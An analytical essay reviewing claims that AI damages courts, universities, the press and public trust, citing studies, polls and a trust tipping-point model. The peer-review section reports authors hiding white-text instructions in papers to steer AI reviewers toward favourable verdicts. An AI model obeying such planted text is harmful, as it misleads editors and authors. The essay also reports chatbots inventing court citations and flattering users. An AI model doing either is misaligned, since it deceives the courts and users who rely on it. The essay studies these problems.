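Courts, universities and news organisations employ many of the people who establish and publish facts, and they increasingly use AI in their own work. Boston University law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025, published in the UC Law Journal in 2026) that this will damage these organisations even if nobody lies or misuses the technology. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", and by civic institutions they mean the rule of law, higher education, the free press and democratic life.

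Suppose a judge uses software that recommends sentences. The software works properly, the company that sells it is honest, and its recommendations are as consistent as those of experienced judges. She follows nearly all of them because it saves time. Over the years she gets less practice at weighing a defendant's circumstances and has less reason to discuss difficult cases with colleagues. Defendants who ask why they got three years learn only that the software recommended it. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises the argument that AI mostly does this kind of harm while working as intended.

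### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. Institutions last by adapting to new circumstances while people go on accepting their authority. For this they need expertise, decisions that people can question, and good relationships among the people involved.
2. AI systems weaken all three when people use them as designed.
3. Pressure to save time and money will lead institutions to use AI widely and with too little care.
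4. An institution that cannot adapt, and that people no longer accept as legitimate, cannot survive.

The second premise relies on the idea of an affordance, a feature of an object that encourages some uses and discourages others. For example, the design of a coffee mug encourages people to lift it to their mouths. AI similarly encourages people to hand over tasks, automate choices and deal with a machine instead of a person.

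Hartzog and Silbey argue that handing tasks to AI harms an institution whether or not the AI gets them right. In their account, AI output looks reliable, so people give it the work they used to learn from. When the output is right, staff lose skills and have less to teach their successors. When it is wrong, someone has to find and fix the mistake. The studies of colonoscopies and of programmers learning new software support the claim about skills. But an institution can still gain if the time it saves is worth more than the skill it loses. For example, few lawyers now know how to search printed case indexes by hand, and this has not made the courts worse.

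Hartzog and Silbey argue that automating decisions makes them harder to question. In one of their examples, an insurer's AI decides which medical bills to pay, and the patient learns only that her costs have risen. In another, the tax office demands $100,000 in back taxes but can't explain how its AI arrived at the figure. Without a reason, the taxpayer can't argue that the rule is unfair or doesn't fit her case, and officials don't find out that the rule needs changing. Hartzog and Silbey add that a machine has no moral courage. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and didn't report an attack, although his orders were to pass such warnings on.

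A human caseworker may act on a hunch and write nothing down, but *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* gives three reasons why AI is even harder to hold to account. A model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer, and nobody can cross-examine the model under oath to find out. It can make millions of decisions, too many for anyone to review one by one. Trade secrets and contracts may also keep investigators from examining it. Better research on how models reason would help with the first problem but not the other two.

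The evidence that AI damages working relationships is thinner. Hartzog and Silbey argue that chatbots replace contact with other people, and that flattery from chatbots leaves users less able to cope with disagreement. They cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Of the workers who had received some, 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy and 37% as less intelligent. But people who send careless work they did without AI probably lose their colleagues' respect too.

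The argument needs the third premise to get from damage to destruction. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson propose that public bodies keep clear lines of human responsibility, make sure staff can check the AI, and use it only where it doesn't undermine the body's purpose. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people with strong incentives to make money or finish quickly will weaken such safeguards. That may be true, but it is a claim about incentives and human weakness, so the argument depends on how people use AI as well as on how companies design it.

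### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers in common-law countries support their arguments with earlier court decisions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers in New York cited six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and in June 2023 a federal judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The New York Times reported that the database contained 509 cases by November 2025. When he started it that spring, he found three or four cases a month, but by then he often received that many in a day.

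This is a small number next to the hundreds of thousands of civil cases that US federal courts alone receive each year, but it includes only the inventions that somebody caught. An invented citation is easier to expose than a disputed recording, because the other side can look it up and has a strong reason to. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim for about £89 million in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The claimant had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

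Courts sometimes miss invented cases too. A trial judge in Georgia signed an order that relied on nonexistent cases, and the state's Court of Appeals threw it out in June 2025. That October, two federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft rulings that the judges had since withdrawn because of errors.

These cases support Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI seems more reliable than it is, even to experts. They are weaker evidence that AI does harm even when it is used properly, since lawyers already had a duty to check what they cite. Courts have responded with fines and new rules, so they can still correct themselves. The Georgia order is more worrying than the total, because a judge is supposed to catch the errors a careless lawyer misses.

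### AI-written papers and reviews

Universities rely on peer review, in which researchers judge one another's work before publication. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI conference, received about 7,300 papers for its 2024 meeting and 19,490 for 2026. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its software on the papers and 75,800 reviews for the 2026 meeting, and it classed 21% of the reviews and about 1% of the papers as entirely AI-written. The company has an interest in finding AI text, and AI researchers probably use AI writing tools more than other scientists do. In 2024 an academic team led by Weixin Liang used a different method to estimate that AI had substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences.

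A peer review is supposed to give the judgement of someone who knows the field. If the reviewer has handed the paper to a chatbot, the author may have to answer an objection that nobody holds. The practice also lets authors cheat by hiding instructions in a paper, which can work only if the reviewer has an AI read it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers with hidden instructions, some in white text, for AI systems to give a favourable review.

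AI can also improve reviews without replacing the reviewer. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues had an AI system comment on reviews that were vague, mistaken or rude, and let the reviewers decide how to respond. Twenty-seven per cent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and independent judges tended to prefer the new versions. This is evidence against the claim that AI weakens expertise by design, because the comments prompted reviewers to do more of their own thinking.

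### News summaries that replace visits

AI news summaries are the clearest case of harm without lies or misuse. A reader asks a search engine why a local hospital is closing and gets an accurate answer above the links. She does not need to visit the newspaper whose reporter found out, so the newspaper earns no advertising money from her visit and has no chance to persuade her to subscribe.

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that produced an AI summary and in 15% of those that did not. When there was a summary, they clicked on a link inside it only 1% of the time. These were searches of all kinds. The comparison was not randomised, and Google tends to show summaries for questions, which may lead to fewer clicks anyway. The Reuters Institute reported in January 2026, using data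 from the analytics company Chartbeat, that Google searches sent 33% fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. Google disputes that its summaries have caused a large drop in visits to websites, and changes to its rankings or in readers' habits could explain part of the fall.

The effect on a newspaper depends on how many of its readers come from searches. If Google supplies 30% of a site's visits and the site loses a third of those, its total visits fall by 10%. A paper funded by subscriptions might survive this easily, while one funded by advertising might have to lay off a reporter.

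Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to harm journalism mainly by burying it under easily produced content, making it blander and weakening its authority. The loss of visits to news sites instead harms journalism by reducing publishers' income. This supports Hartzog and Silbey's broad conclusion that AI can damage the press even when nobody misuses it, but it has little to do with the three weaknesses on which they base their argument.

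### Flooding an institution with input

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* focuses more on what reaches an institution from outside. It describes institutions as systems that take in demands and information from the public, process them, and report their decisions back so that people can respond. AI can break the connection between these stages even if every incoming message is honest and polite.

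Writing an appeal or a complaint used to take effort, which kept the number low enough for officials to read them. Even so, after the 2020 US election, activists sent Maricopa County in Arizona so many requests for public records that it had to take staff away from running elections to answer them. They did this without generative AI, which makes such requests far easier to write.

Such an office is fragile in Taleb's sense. Suppose it can process 100 submissions in an eight-hour day, and that they arrive at random. In the standard model of a simple queue, a submission spends an average of

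1/(100 − n)

working days in the office, where n is the average number that arrive per day. At 80 a day, this comes to 24 minutes. At 90 it is 48 minutes, and at 99 it is a full working day. Above 100, the backlog grows for as long as the flood lasts.

AI can also help the office work faster. If it doubled daily submissions from 80 to 160 and the number the office could process from 100 to 200, the average time would fall from 24 minutes to 12. But the software that sorts the submissions would then help decide whose complaint a human reads. A flood of submissions from outside can therefore push an institution into the kind of automation that Hartzog and Silbey warn about.

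Institutions can instead limit what they accept. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, a 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes how the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-written. It later reopened, saying it could tell AI-written submissions from human ones well enough. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round. A limit like this affects few honest researchers. Fees and complicated forms would do more harm, because they mostly deter people with little money or time.

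Another way to avoid flooding is to choose participants at random. In 2024 Taiwan invited 447 randomly selected citizens to discuss fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. The resulting law made platforms liable for such advertisements, and their number fell by 94% within a year. The law probably worked, but elected politicians might have written an equally good one without the citizens' discussion. Random selection wouldn't work for courts or benefit offices, which have to hear everyone with a claim.

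### From weakening to destruction

None of these developments shows an institution close to destruction. Hartzog and Silbey write that an institution acquires a half-life as soon as it deploys AI, but they don't estimate its length. If it were two centuries, reformers would have plenty of time. One of their main examples also fits their argument poorly. The Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up in 2025, used AI to monitor federal employees and combine data that agencies had deliberately kept separate. Its leaders had set out to cut those agencies, so their choices may explain more of the damage than the design of the software.

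The article's conclusion is more cautious than its title. It says that AI will destroy institutions, or leave them too weak to survive, if they adopt it fully and carelessly. It also calls for rules to prevent this, including bans on facial-recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data. If such rules could work, destruction isn't inevitable. A footnote describes how universities successfully resisted companies that offered law schools cheap access to legal databases on condition that they trained students to use them. The universities built free databases of their own. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the article but wants "Generative" added to its title, because he thinks the critique applies to current approaches, not to every possible kind of AI. But Hartzog and Silbey also mean to include predictive systems, such as facial recognition.

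History gives some reason to expect institutions to adapt. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the article for the legal website Jotwell in April 2026, considers the objection that newspapers survived the move from typewriters and typesetting machines to computers. He accepts it but thinks it misses the article's main strength, which is its attention to the relationships and hierarchies that hold an institution together. He also recalls a typesetters' strike that failed to stop the new machines but contributed to the closure of four newspapers. Journalism survived as an institution, although some of its organisations did not. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* answers the same objection by arguing that institutions may now have years to adapt rather than decades, and that AI may weaken the capacities they need to do so. The first point is plausible, but the second assumes that the damage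 has already gone quite far, when courts and conferences are still changing their rules.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a reply to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, which is reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he asks what they are comparing AI-using institutions with. He thinks they are using courts and universities as they ought to work, when the fair comparison is with the ones that exist. American newspapers, for example, cut their newsroom staff from 71,000 to 31,000 between 2008 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time and that removing AI would not necessarily fix them, but they argue that adding it will make matters worse. This answers the objection that they ignore earlier decline, but it doesn't show that AI harms a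 badly run court as much as it would harm a good one.

Perlman's best example is access to justice. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant facing eviction may have to choose between a chatbot that makes mistakes and no help at all. Schneier and Sanders make a similar point about scientists whose first language isn't English, who used to have to pay for help with their writing. Hartzog and Silbey's warnings about efficiency don't address this objection, because the benefit goes to people the institution was failing to serve. Chatbots also lead to more court filings, some of which cite invented cases. A court that banned AI-written filings would save its staff time, but partly by turning away people who can't afford a lawyer.

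## Whether trust has fallen, and how far AI is the cause

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, 16% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in newspapers. In June 2026, 17% did (Gallup, 2026). Confidence in television news rose from 11% to 14% over the same period. Confidence in both is very low, but neither figure was lower in 2026 than in 2022, which is some evidence against the prediction that generative AI would wreck trust in the press within a few years.

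Even if trust has clearly fallen, AI might not be the cause, and people might have had good reason to trust less.

### Trust before and after ChatGPT

Generalised trust has declined in some countries and risen in others. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who thought most people could be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. The Pew Research Center found the same share, 34%, in 2023 and 2024. In Denmark the share rose from 47% in 1979 to 79% in 2009. Kim Sønderskov and Peter Dinesen attribute part of the rise to more education and greater trust in the state.

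Whether trust has fallen depends on the institution. In 2025 Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues combined 3,377 surveys from 143 countries, covering 1958 to 2019. In democracies, trust in parliaments fell by about nine percentage points between 1990 and 2019, while trust in the police rose by about thirteen. Both changes came before generative AI was widely used, so it can't explain them.

Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* puts average confidence in 14 institutions at 27% in June 2026, the same as in 2022 and one point above the record low of 2023. Twelve of the 14 are at or near their lowest levels. Confidence has been falling since 1979, but mostly in a few steep drops, each followed by a partial recovery at best. Gallup's explanations include recessions, the Iraq War, clergy abuse scandals and growing political polarisation, but not AI. Republicans are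 now 13 points more confident than Democrats, because people's confidence increasingly depends on who is in power.

There are exceptions. Banks and organised labour are each seven points above their lows, and 67% of Americans have confidence in small business. In an earlier Gallup poll, more than half of adults trusted their state and local governments and the American people as a whole. Large technology companies have done worst recently. Confidence in them fell from 32% in 2020 to 20% in 2026, and the share of people with little or no confidence in them rose by nine points in the last year. AI may be one reason, but the poll can't separate its effect from that of everything else these companies do.

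Trust in news has fallen further. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* puts the share of Americans who trusted the mass media at 68 to 72% in the 1970s, 53% in 1997 and 28% in 2025. It was 34% in 2022, so it has dropped six points since ChatGPT came out, but it had also dropped six points in the two years before that.

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* surveys people in many countries on whether they can trust most news most of the time. The survey runs early in the year, so its 2022 figures also predate ChatGPT.

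| Trust most news most of the time | 2015 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 68% | 69% | 67% |
| Germany | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| United Kingdom | 51% | 34% | 35% |
| United States | 32% | 26% | 30% |

Trust in news fell by a third in Britain before ChatGPT existed and has not fallen since. In Germany it has fallen five points since 2022, but it fell ten in the seven years before. Finns have the same chatbots and deepfakes, and they trust the news about as much as they did in 2015. If AI has had a large effect on trust in news, it isn't visible in these figures.

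### When less trust is an improvement

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 lectures *A Question of Trust* that people should aim to place trust well, which may mean trusting some people less. Trust is well placed when it matches how reliable a source is on the matter in question. Losing trust can make a person's judgment more accurate, as when a Catholic loses confidence in her church after learning that bishops protected abusive priests. It can also make it less accurate, as when a parent stops trusting doctors and refuses a measles vaccine, leaving her child at greater risk of the disease.

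General questions about trust can't show whether people have become better or worse at telling true reports from false ones. Suppose people see equal numbers of each, and believe 70% of the true reports and 30% of the false. If those figures fall to 65% and 20%, the gap widens from 40 points to 45, and people's trust is better placed. If they fall to 60% and 25%, the gap narrows to 35 points. In both cases the share of all reports that people believe falls from 50% to 42.5%, so a survey that asked only whether they trusted the news might show the same decline. A better test is whether people can tell genuine news from false. *Echoes of Doubt* uses this test to judge lessons about generative AI.

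### An experiment with newspaper readers

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment with 17,199 readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper, reported in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026). Each reader took one of two short picture quizzes in early 2025. Readers assigned to the AI quiz looked at three pairs of pictures and said which ones AI had made. They got 28% right, against 25% expected from guessing. The comparison group said which countries similar pictures came from and got 88% right.

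The AI quiz raised people's concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also reduced their trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. (Campante and colleagues give 0.1 in the summary of their 2025 working paper.) The drop in trust was very small. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the newspaper fell by 0.02 from 2.9, while trust in Instagram fell by 0.05 from about 0.8, so the gap between the two widened slightly.

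But the same readers made 2.5% more visits to the newspaper's website over the next three days than the comparison group did. This effect shrank over the following weeks until the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months after the quiz, about 3% of the AI group had cancelled, compared with about 4% of the comparison group.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which readers want accurate news and compare sources. Suppose a careful newspaper gets 2% of its stories wrong and a social media feed gets 10% wrong. If AI raises these figures to 4% and 25%, readers should trust both less, but they have more reason to read the newspaper because the feed has worsened more. The model predicts this only for outlets that can keep out much of the false material, so a newspaper that printed fakes as readily as everyone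 else would lose readers.

One concern is that the AI quiz was much harder, and that people may have reacted to doing badly rather than to the subject. The team checked this in the comparison group, where readers who found their quiz hard behaved much like those who found it easy. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the team did not assign difficulty at random.

It is harder to say how far the result applies to other people. Ninety-four per cent of participants already subscribed, so nearly all had a newspaper they trusted to turn to. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers didn't change their habits. Someone who gets her news from TikTok and trusts no newspaper might respond to the same quiz by giving up on news. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern about misinformation and was precise enough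 to rule out one as large as the original. It found no effect on trust either, but for every outlet except *Süddeutsche Zeitung* the sample was too small to rule out an effect as small as the original. One of the researchers works for the newspaper, which can use the result in its marketing.

The quiz tested what happens when people learn that they can't recognise AI pictures. It didn't expose them to years of fakes, which might do more damage. Even so, the experiment is good evidence against the assumption that people who trust a source less will stop using it.

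### Warnings that make people doubt the truth

In earlier experiments, deepfake warnings led people to dismiss genuine political videos. General warnings about misinformation can have a similar effect. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, tips on spotting misinformation and news coverage of the misinformation problem in three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three interventions reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones.

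Labelling news as AI-generated can also make people doubt true headlines. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the US and UK and labelled some as AI-generated. The label made people think a headline was less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was only a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It occurred because most people took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

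These side effects depend on what the advice says. Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Hoes gave 3,919 Americans different tips on judging the news. Tips on recognising reliable news helped people tell true stories from false ones and raised their trust in traditional media. This advice is probably safer than telling people that anything could be fake.

### The elections that deepfakes were supposed to decide

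*The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) surveyed 21 specialists in AI, policy and disinformation in 2025, and 19 of them put election interference by deepfake video among the three most urgent risks. The sample is tiny and came partly from the researchers' personal contacts, so the result shows what some well-informed people fear, not how likely it is to happen.

The most famous case is Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023. Two days before the vote, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. Both said it was fake, but the law restricted campaign coverage at that point, which made it harder to respond. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's by 18% to 23%, and some foreign commentators called it the first election that a deepfake had swung.

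The evidence that the fake recording cost Progressive Slovakia the election is poor. Commentators cited two exit polls that had put the party ahead. Exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so persuasion by the recording can't explain why those polls were wrong. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in 2024 that two other factors mattered more: many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions, and politicians had been spreading false claims about the election for months. The recording may have changed some votes, but nobody knows how many.

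In 2024 countries with about half the world's population held national elections, and several teams looked for the effects of AI on them. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British campaign and 11 during the European and French elections, with no sign that any changed a result. They also found voters who were unsure whether genuine material was real. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world and concluded that half were not meant to deceive anyone. For the other half, they thought someone could have produced a similar effect cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year, though Meta had an interest in reporting a low number.

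Romania's presidential election of November 2024 was the most serious case of online interference. The constitutional court annulled the first round after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, an outsider who unexpectedly won it. The agencies mainly described networks of accounts and paid influencers, so the case is poor evidence about deepfakes. But it shows that suspected manipulation can stop an election even if nobody establishes how many votes it changed.

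In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. The fake was much more convincing than anything available in 2020, and it could plausibly have kept her supporters at home. Broadcasters and her campaign quickly denied the story, and her large lead may have protected her. She won with 63% of the vote.

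The second *International AI Safety Report*, published by Bengio and colleagues in February 2026, says the use of AI for manipulation is documented but not widespread, and may grow as AI improves. It contrasts this with laboratory experiments, in which AI content can change people's beliefs as much as human writing does. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The American midterm elections in November 2026 will be a larger test than the 2024 elections, because the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3 didn't exist in 2024.

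### How much misinformation people want

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier predicted much of this in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They considered three ways generative AI might make misinformation worse and argued that fears about its effect were overblown.

AI could produce more misinformation, but there was already far more than anyone could read, and most people don't look for it. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of the American voters they tracked on Twitter in 2016 accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. People who do want misinformation, often because they distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views, can already find it easily. If they read as much of it as they have time for, a larger supply won't make them read more.

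Simon and colleagues also responded to the worry that AI could make misinformation more convincing. They argued that people who spread misinformation seldom need better fakes, because a real photograph with a false caption works well enough, and that anyone who wanted them could already use editing software. The last worry was that AI could tailor misinformation to each reader. They replied that tailored messages persuade little better than ordinary ones and still have to reach people who are busy with other things.

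Simon and Altay revisited the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They concluded that AI had mattered much less than many people had predicted, and that worrying about it could distract from older threats to democracy. The large persuasion experiments have since supported their view of tailored messages. They give less support to their view of persuasion in general, because chatbots changed opinions more than skilled human persuaders did.

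The argument about demand is convincing for false stories that people choose to read, but less so for chatbots, because someone who asks a chatbot a question wants a true answer and may still get a false one. In 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters, led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, checked about 3,000 answers from four popular AI assistants to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources.

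These errors don't necessarily leave people worse informed, since people also make mistakes when they search by themselves. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13% of eligible British voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote in 2024. In their experiments, people who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. Both studies can be right, because a wrong source or a missing qualification is a serious fault in journalism but may not stop a reader from learning the main facts.

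Low demand for false news also offers little protection against the AI-run accounts that Schroeder and colleagues warn about. A woman who ignores political news may still notice that everyone in her online gardening group seems to oppose a new housing estate. One researcher surveyed by Loth and colleagues considered personal persuasion by text a bigger threat to democracy than a fake video, because others can at least debunk the video. Nobody has yet shown that AI-run accounts have changed opinion on a large scale, but a study of how many false articles people read wouldn't detect such a change.

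### Would better politics make deepfakes more dangerous?

Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, gives another reason why deepfakes have had so little effect on elections. He argues that politics is already so full of spin, broken promises and lies that voters are sceptical of everything. They dismiss suspicious videos, so forgers have little reason to make them. He rejects the explanation that deepfakes aren't yet good enough, because criminals used a cloned voice to steal $243,000 from a British energy company in 2019, and deepfake pornography has harmed many women.

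This leads to what he calls a catch-22, in which voters remain badly informed if politics stays dishonest but become easier to deceive if it improves. Suppose reformers made politicians honest, perhaps with penalties for lying and a way to recall those who did. Voters would gradually become more willing to believe political information. Deepfakes would then fool more of them, so more people would make deepfakes. Deepfakes are therefore a reason against reform, though Cavedon-Taylor doesn't claim that it outweighs the reasons in favour. He presents this as a possibility to prepare for, not a forecast.

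His evidence that deepfakes have failed is weaker than he suggests. He cites a 2023 advertisement in which Ron DeSantis's campaign used fake pictures of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government doctor whom many Republicans disliked. DeSantis lost the nomination, but he was so far behind that the pictures could have helped him considerably without changing the outcome.

The catch-22 also assumes that voters who trust politicians more will trust anonymous videos more, but they might trust such videos less. In a country with honest politicians, a candidate who says a recording of her is fake is more likely to be telling the truth, and voters have more reason to believe her. Cavedon-Taylor replies to a related point that honest politicians have no duty to correct false beliefs about their rivals. That is reasonable, but newspapers and election officials could correct them, and they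 would also be more credible in such a country. The German readers who learned how easily pictures could fool them went to a source they trusted. If Cavedon-Taylor is right, deepfakes should do more damage in Denmark or Finland than in countries where few people trust politicians, and researchers could check this.

### Effects that these methods could miss

Polls are too imprecise to detect the effect of most single fakes. If a fake recording lowered a candidate's support from 50% to 49%, a polling company would need to interview about 39,000 people before it appeared and another 39,000 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Most polls include about a thousand people. Yet George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Reviews that found no sign that fakes changed results in 2024 therefore rule out large effects in the elections they covered,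 but not small ones that could decide a close race.

Slow changes are just as hard to detect. If AI reduced trust in news by half a percentage point a year, the drop after four years would be two points, which is within the margin of error of a typical national poll. After 20 years it would be ten points, but by then many other causes would also have affected trust, making AI's share hard to isolate.

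AI may also have kept trust from recovering. Gallup notes that past drops in confidence eventually reversed, at least in part, whereas average confidence has now been below 30% for five consecutive years. This is consistent with AI holding back a recovery, but also with polarisation or high prices doing so, both of which predate ChatGPT.

Experiments have a different limitation. They compare people who received a warning or saw a fake with people who didn't, but both groups have usually heard of deepfakes already, so the comparison can't detect any doubt they share. Social media companies could partly address this by removing AI-made videos from the feeds of some randomly chosen users for a year, then comparing how well those users and everyone else told true news from false. Even this would underestimate the effect, because the users without AI videos would still hear about them from friends.

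## Sudden collapse and gradual erosion

Even if AI reduced trust by only half a percentage point a year, people might not have decades to respond, because the consequences could come suddenly. During the 1990s, for example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more and more from consulting for the companies it audited, and its auditors approved false accounts at Waste Management and elsewhere, but most clients stayed. Then the energy company Enron, another client, went bankrupt in December 2001, and the public learned that Andersen staff had shredded documents about it. Clients left within months, and in August 2002 the firm gave up auditing American public companies. The Supreme Court overturned its criminal conviction in 2005, but by then it had few staff and no audit clients, and it never returned to auditing.

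The usual contrast between catastrophic and gradual harm conflates how fast the cause acts, how fast the effect follows and whether anyone can reverse it. At Andersen the cause was slow, the effect was sudden and nobody could undo it. In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. The brand's market share fell from about 37% to 7% but recovered most of the loss within a year, so cause and effect were both sudden and the damage was largely reversible. The fall in trust in parliaments since 1990 has been slow throughout, and nobody knows whether it is reversible.

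How bad a disaster is depends most on whether humanity can recover from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls a disaster catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if humanity can never regain its potential. Neither definition mentions speed. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes risks that build up through repeated everyday use of AI, and argues that they get too little attention because no single event clearly breaks a safety requirement. Although these risks build up gradually, the harm they cause could still be sudden or slow.

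### A model with a tipping point

A short equation shows how a slow cause can have a sudden effect that is hard to reverse. Let x be the level of trust in a society, where 1 is ordinary trust, 0 is indifference and −1 is widespread distrust. Let h stand for the conditions that support trust, such as honest officials and news that people can check. Trust changes at the rate

dx/dt = h + x − x³.

The first term means that better conditions raise trust. The second makes both trust and distrust reinforce themselves, since people who trust one another cooperate, which gives them more reason to trust, while people who expect to be cheated may cheat first. The third stops either from growing without limit. This is a textbook equation for tipping points, but nobody has fitted it to data on trust, so its numbers illustrate a pattern and can't predict what any real society will do.

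Suppose conditions worsen slowly from 0.4 to −0.4, then slowly improve again, and trust has time to settle at each step.

| Conditions (h) | Trust as conditions worsen | Trust as conditions improve again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 | 1.09 | −0.88 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | −1.09 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | −1.15 |
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |

As h falls, trust at first declines only a little. When h drops below −0.385, the trusting state disappears and trust falls abruptly to about −1.15, although conditions have hardly changed. Returning h to −0.38, or even to 0, doesn't restore trust, because distrust now sustains itself. Trust recovers only once h exceeds +0.385. This failure to return to the old state when the pressure is removed is called hysteresis.

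Gradual erosion also makes it easier for a scandal to tip a society into lasting distrust. When h is 0, the scandal has to lower trust by more than 1. When h is −0.3, a drop of 0.45 is enough, and when h is −0.38, a drop of 0.11 is enough.

These results depend on trust reinforcing itself. If the equation were dx/dt = h − x, trust would settle at h. It would fall by as much as conditions worsened and recover when they improved.

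### Whether trust behaves this way

The best-known evidence is about how people react to good and bad news. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. Students rated 45 invented news events about a nuclear power station, and the bad ones affected their trust much more than the good ones. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon found the same asymmetry when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But trust can also be hard to change. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found evidence that the effect of news about nuclear power or food depended partly on how much people already trusted the industry.

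Trust can be easier to lose than to gain without having a tipping point. If a regulator lost three points of trust with every scandal and gained one with every success, three successes would still make up for a scandal. A good regulator has far more successes than scandals, though few of the successes make the news. The surveys asked people how they would react to single events, which is weak evidence about how their trust would change over years.

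A better reason to expect hysteresis is that people who lose trust often stop gathering the evidence that could restore it. Someone who cancels her newspaper won't notice if it improves. Distrust can also outlast its cause. In 2021 Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared parts of East Germany where the Stasi, the secret police, had employed more or fewer informers. They found that long after the Stasi had gone, people in areas with more informers still trusted strangers and institutions less. Hysteresis could explain this, but so could a very slow recovery.

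Trust has also recovered, sometimes strongly. Gallup found that Americans' confidence in their armed forces rose from 50% in 1981 to 85% in March 1991, just after victory in the Gulf War. This and the Tylenol case are evidence that lost trust can be regained. But they don't rule out hysteresis, because in both cases conditions became better than they were before trust fell. Tylenol's maker, for example, recalled some 31 million bottles and put new ones in tamper-resistant packaging. To test for hysteresis, researchers would need cases where conditions returned only to their old level.

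The American polls described earlier, with their steep drops and partial recoveries, loosely fit the equation, but a series of unrelated bad events would explain them just as well. Bank runs show that some kinds of trust have tipping points, but nobody has shown that trust in strangers, courts or the press has one.

### Warning signs

If a society were close to a tipping point, small dips in trust should last longer than they used to. In the equation, a small dip takes about ten times as long to fade when h is −0.38 as when h is 0. Ecologists have found this kind of slowing in a lake shortly before its food web changed, and in laboratory yeast as the population neared collapse.

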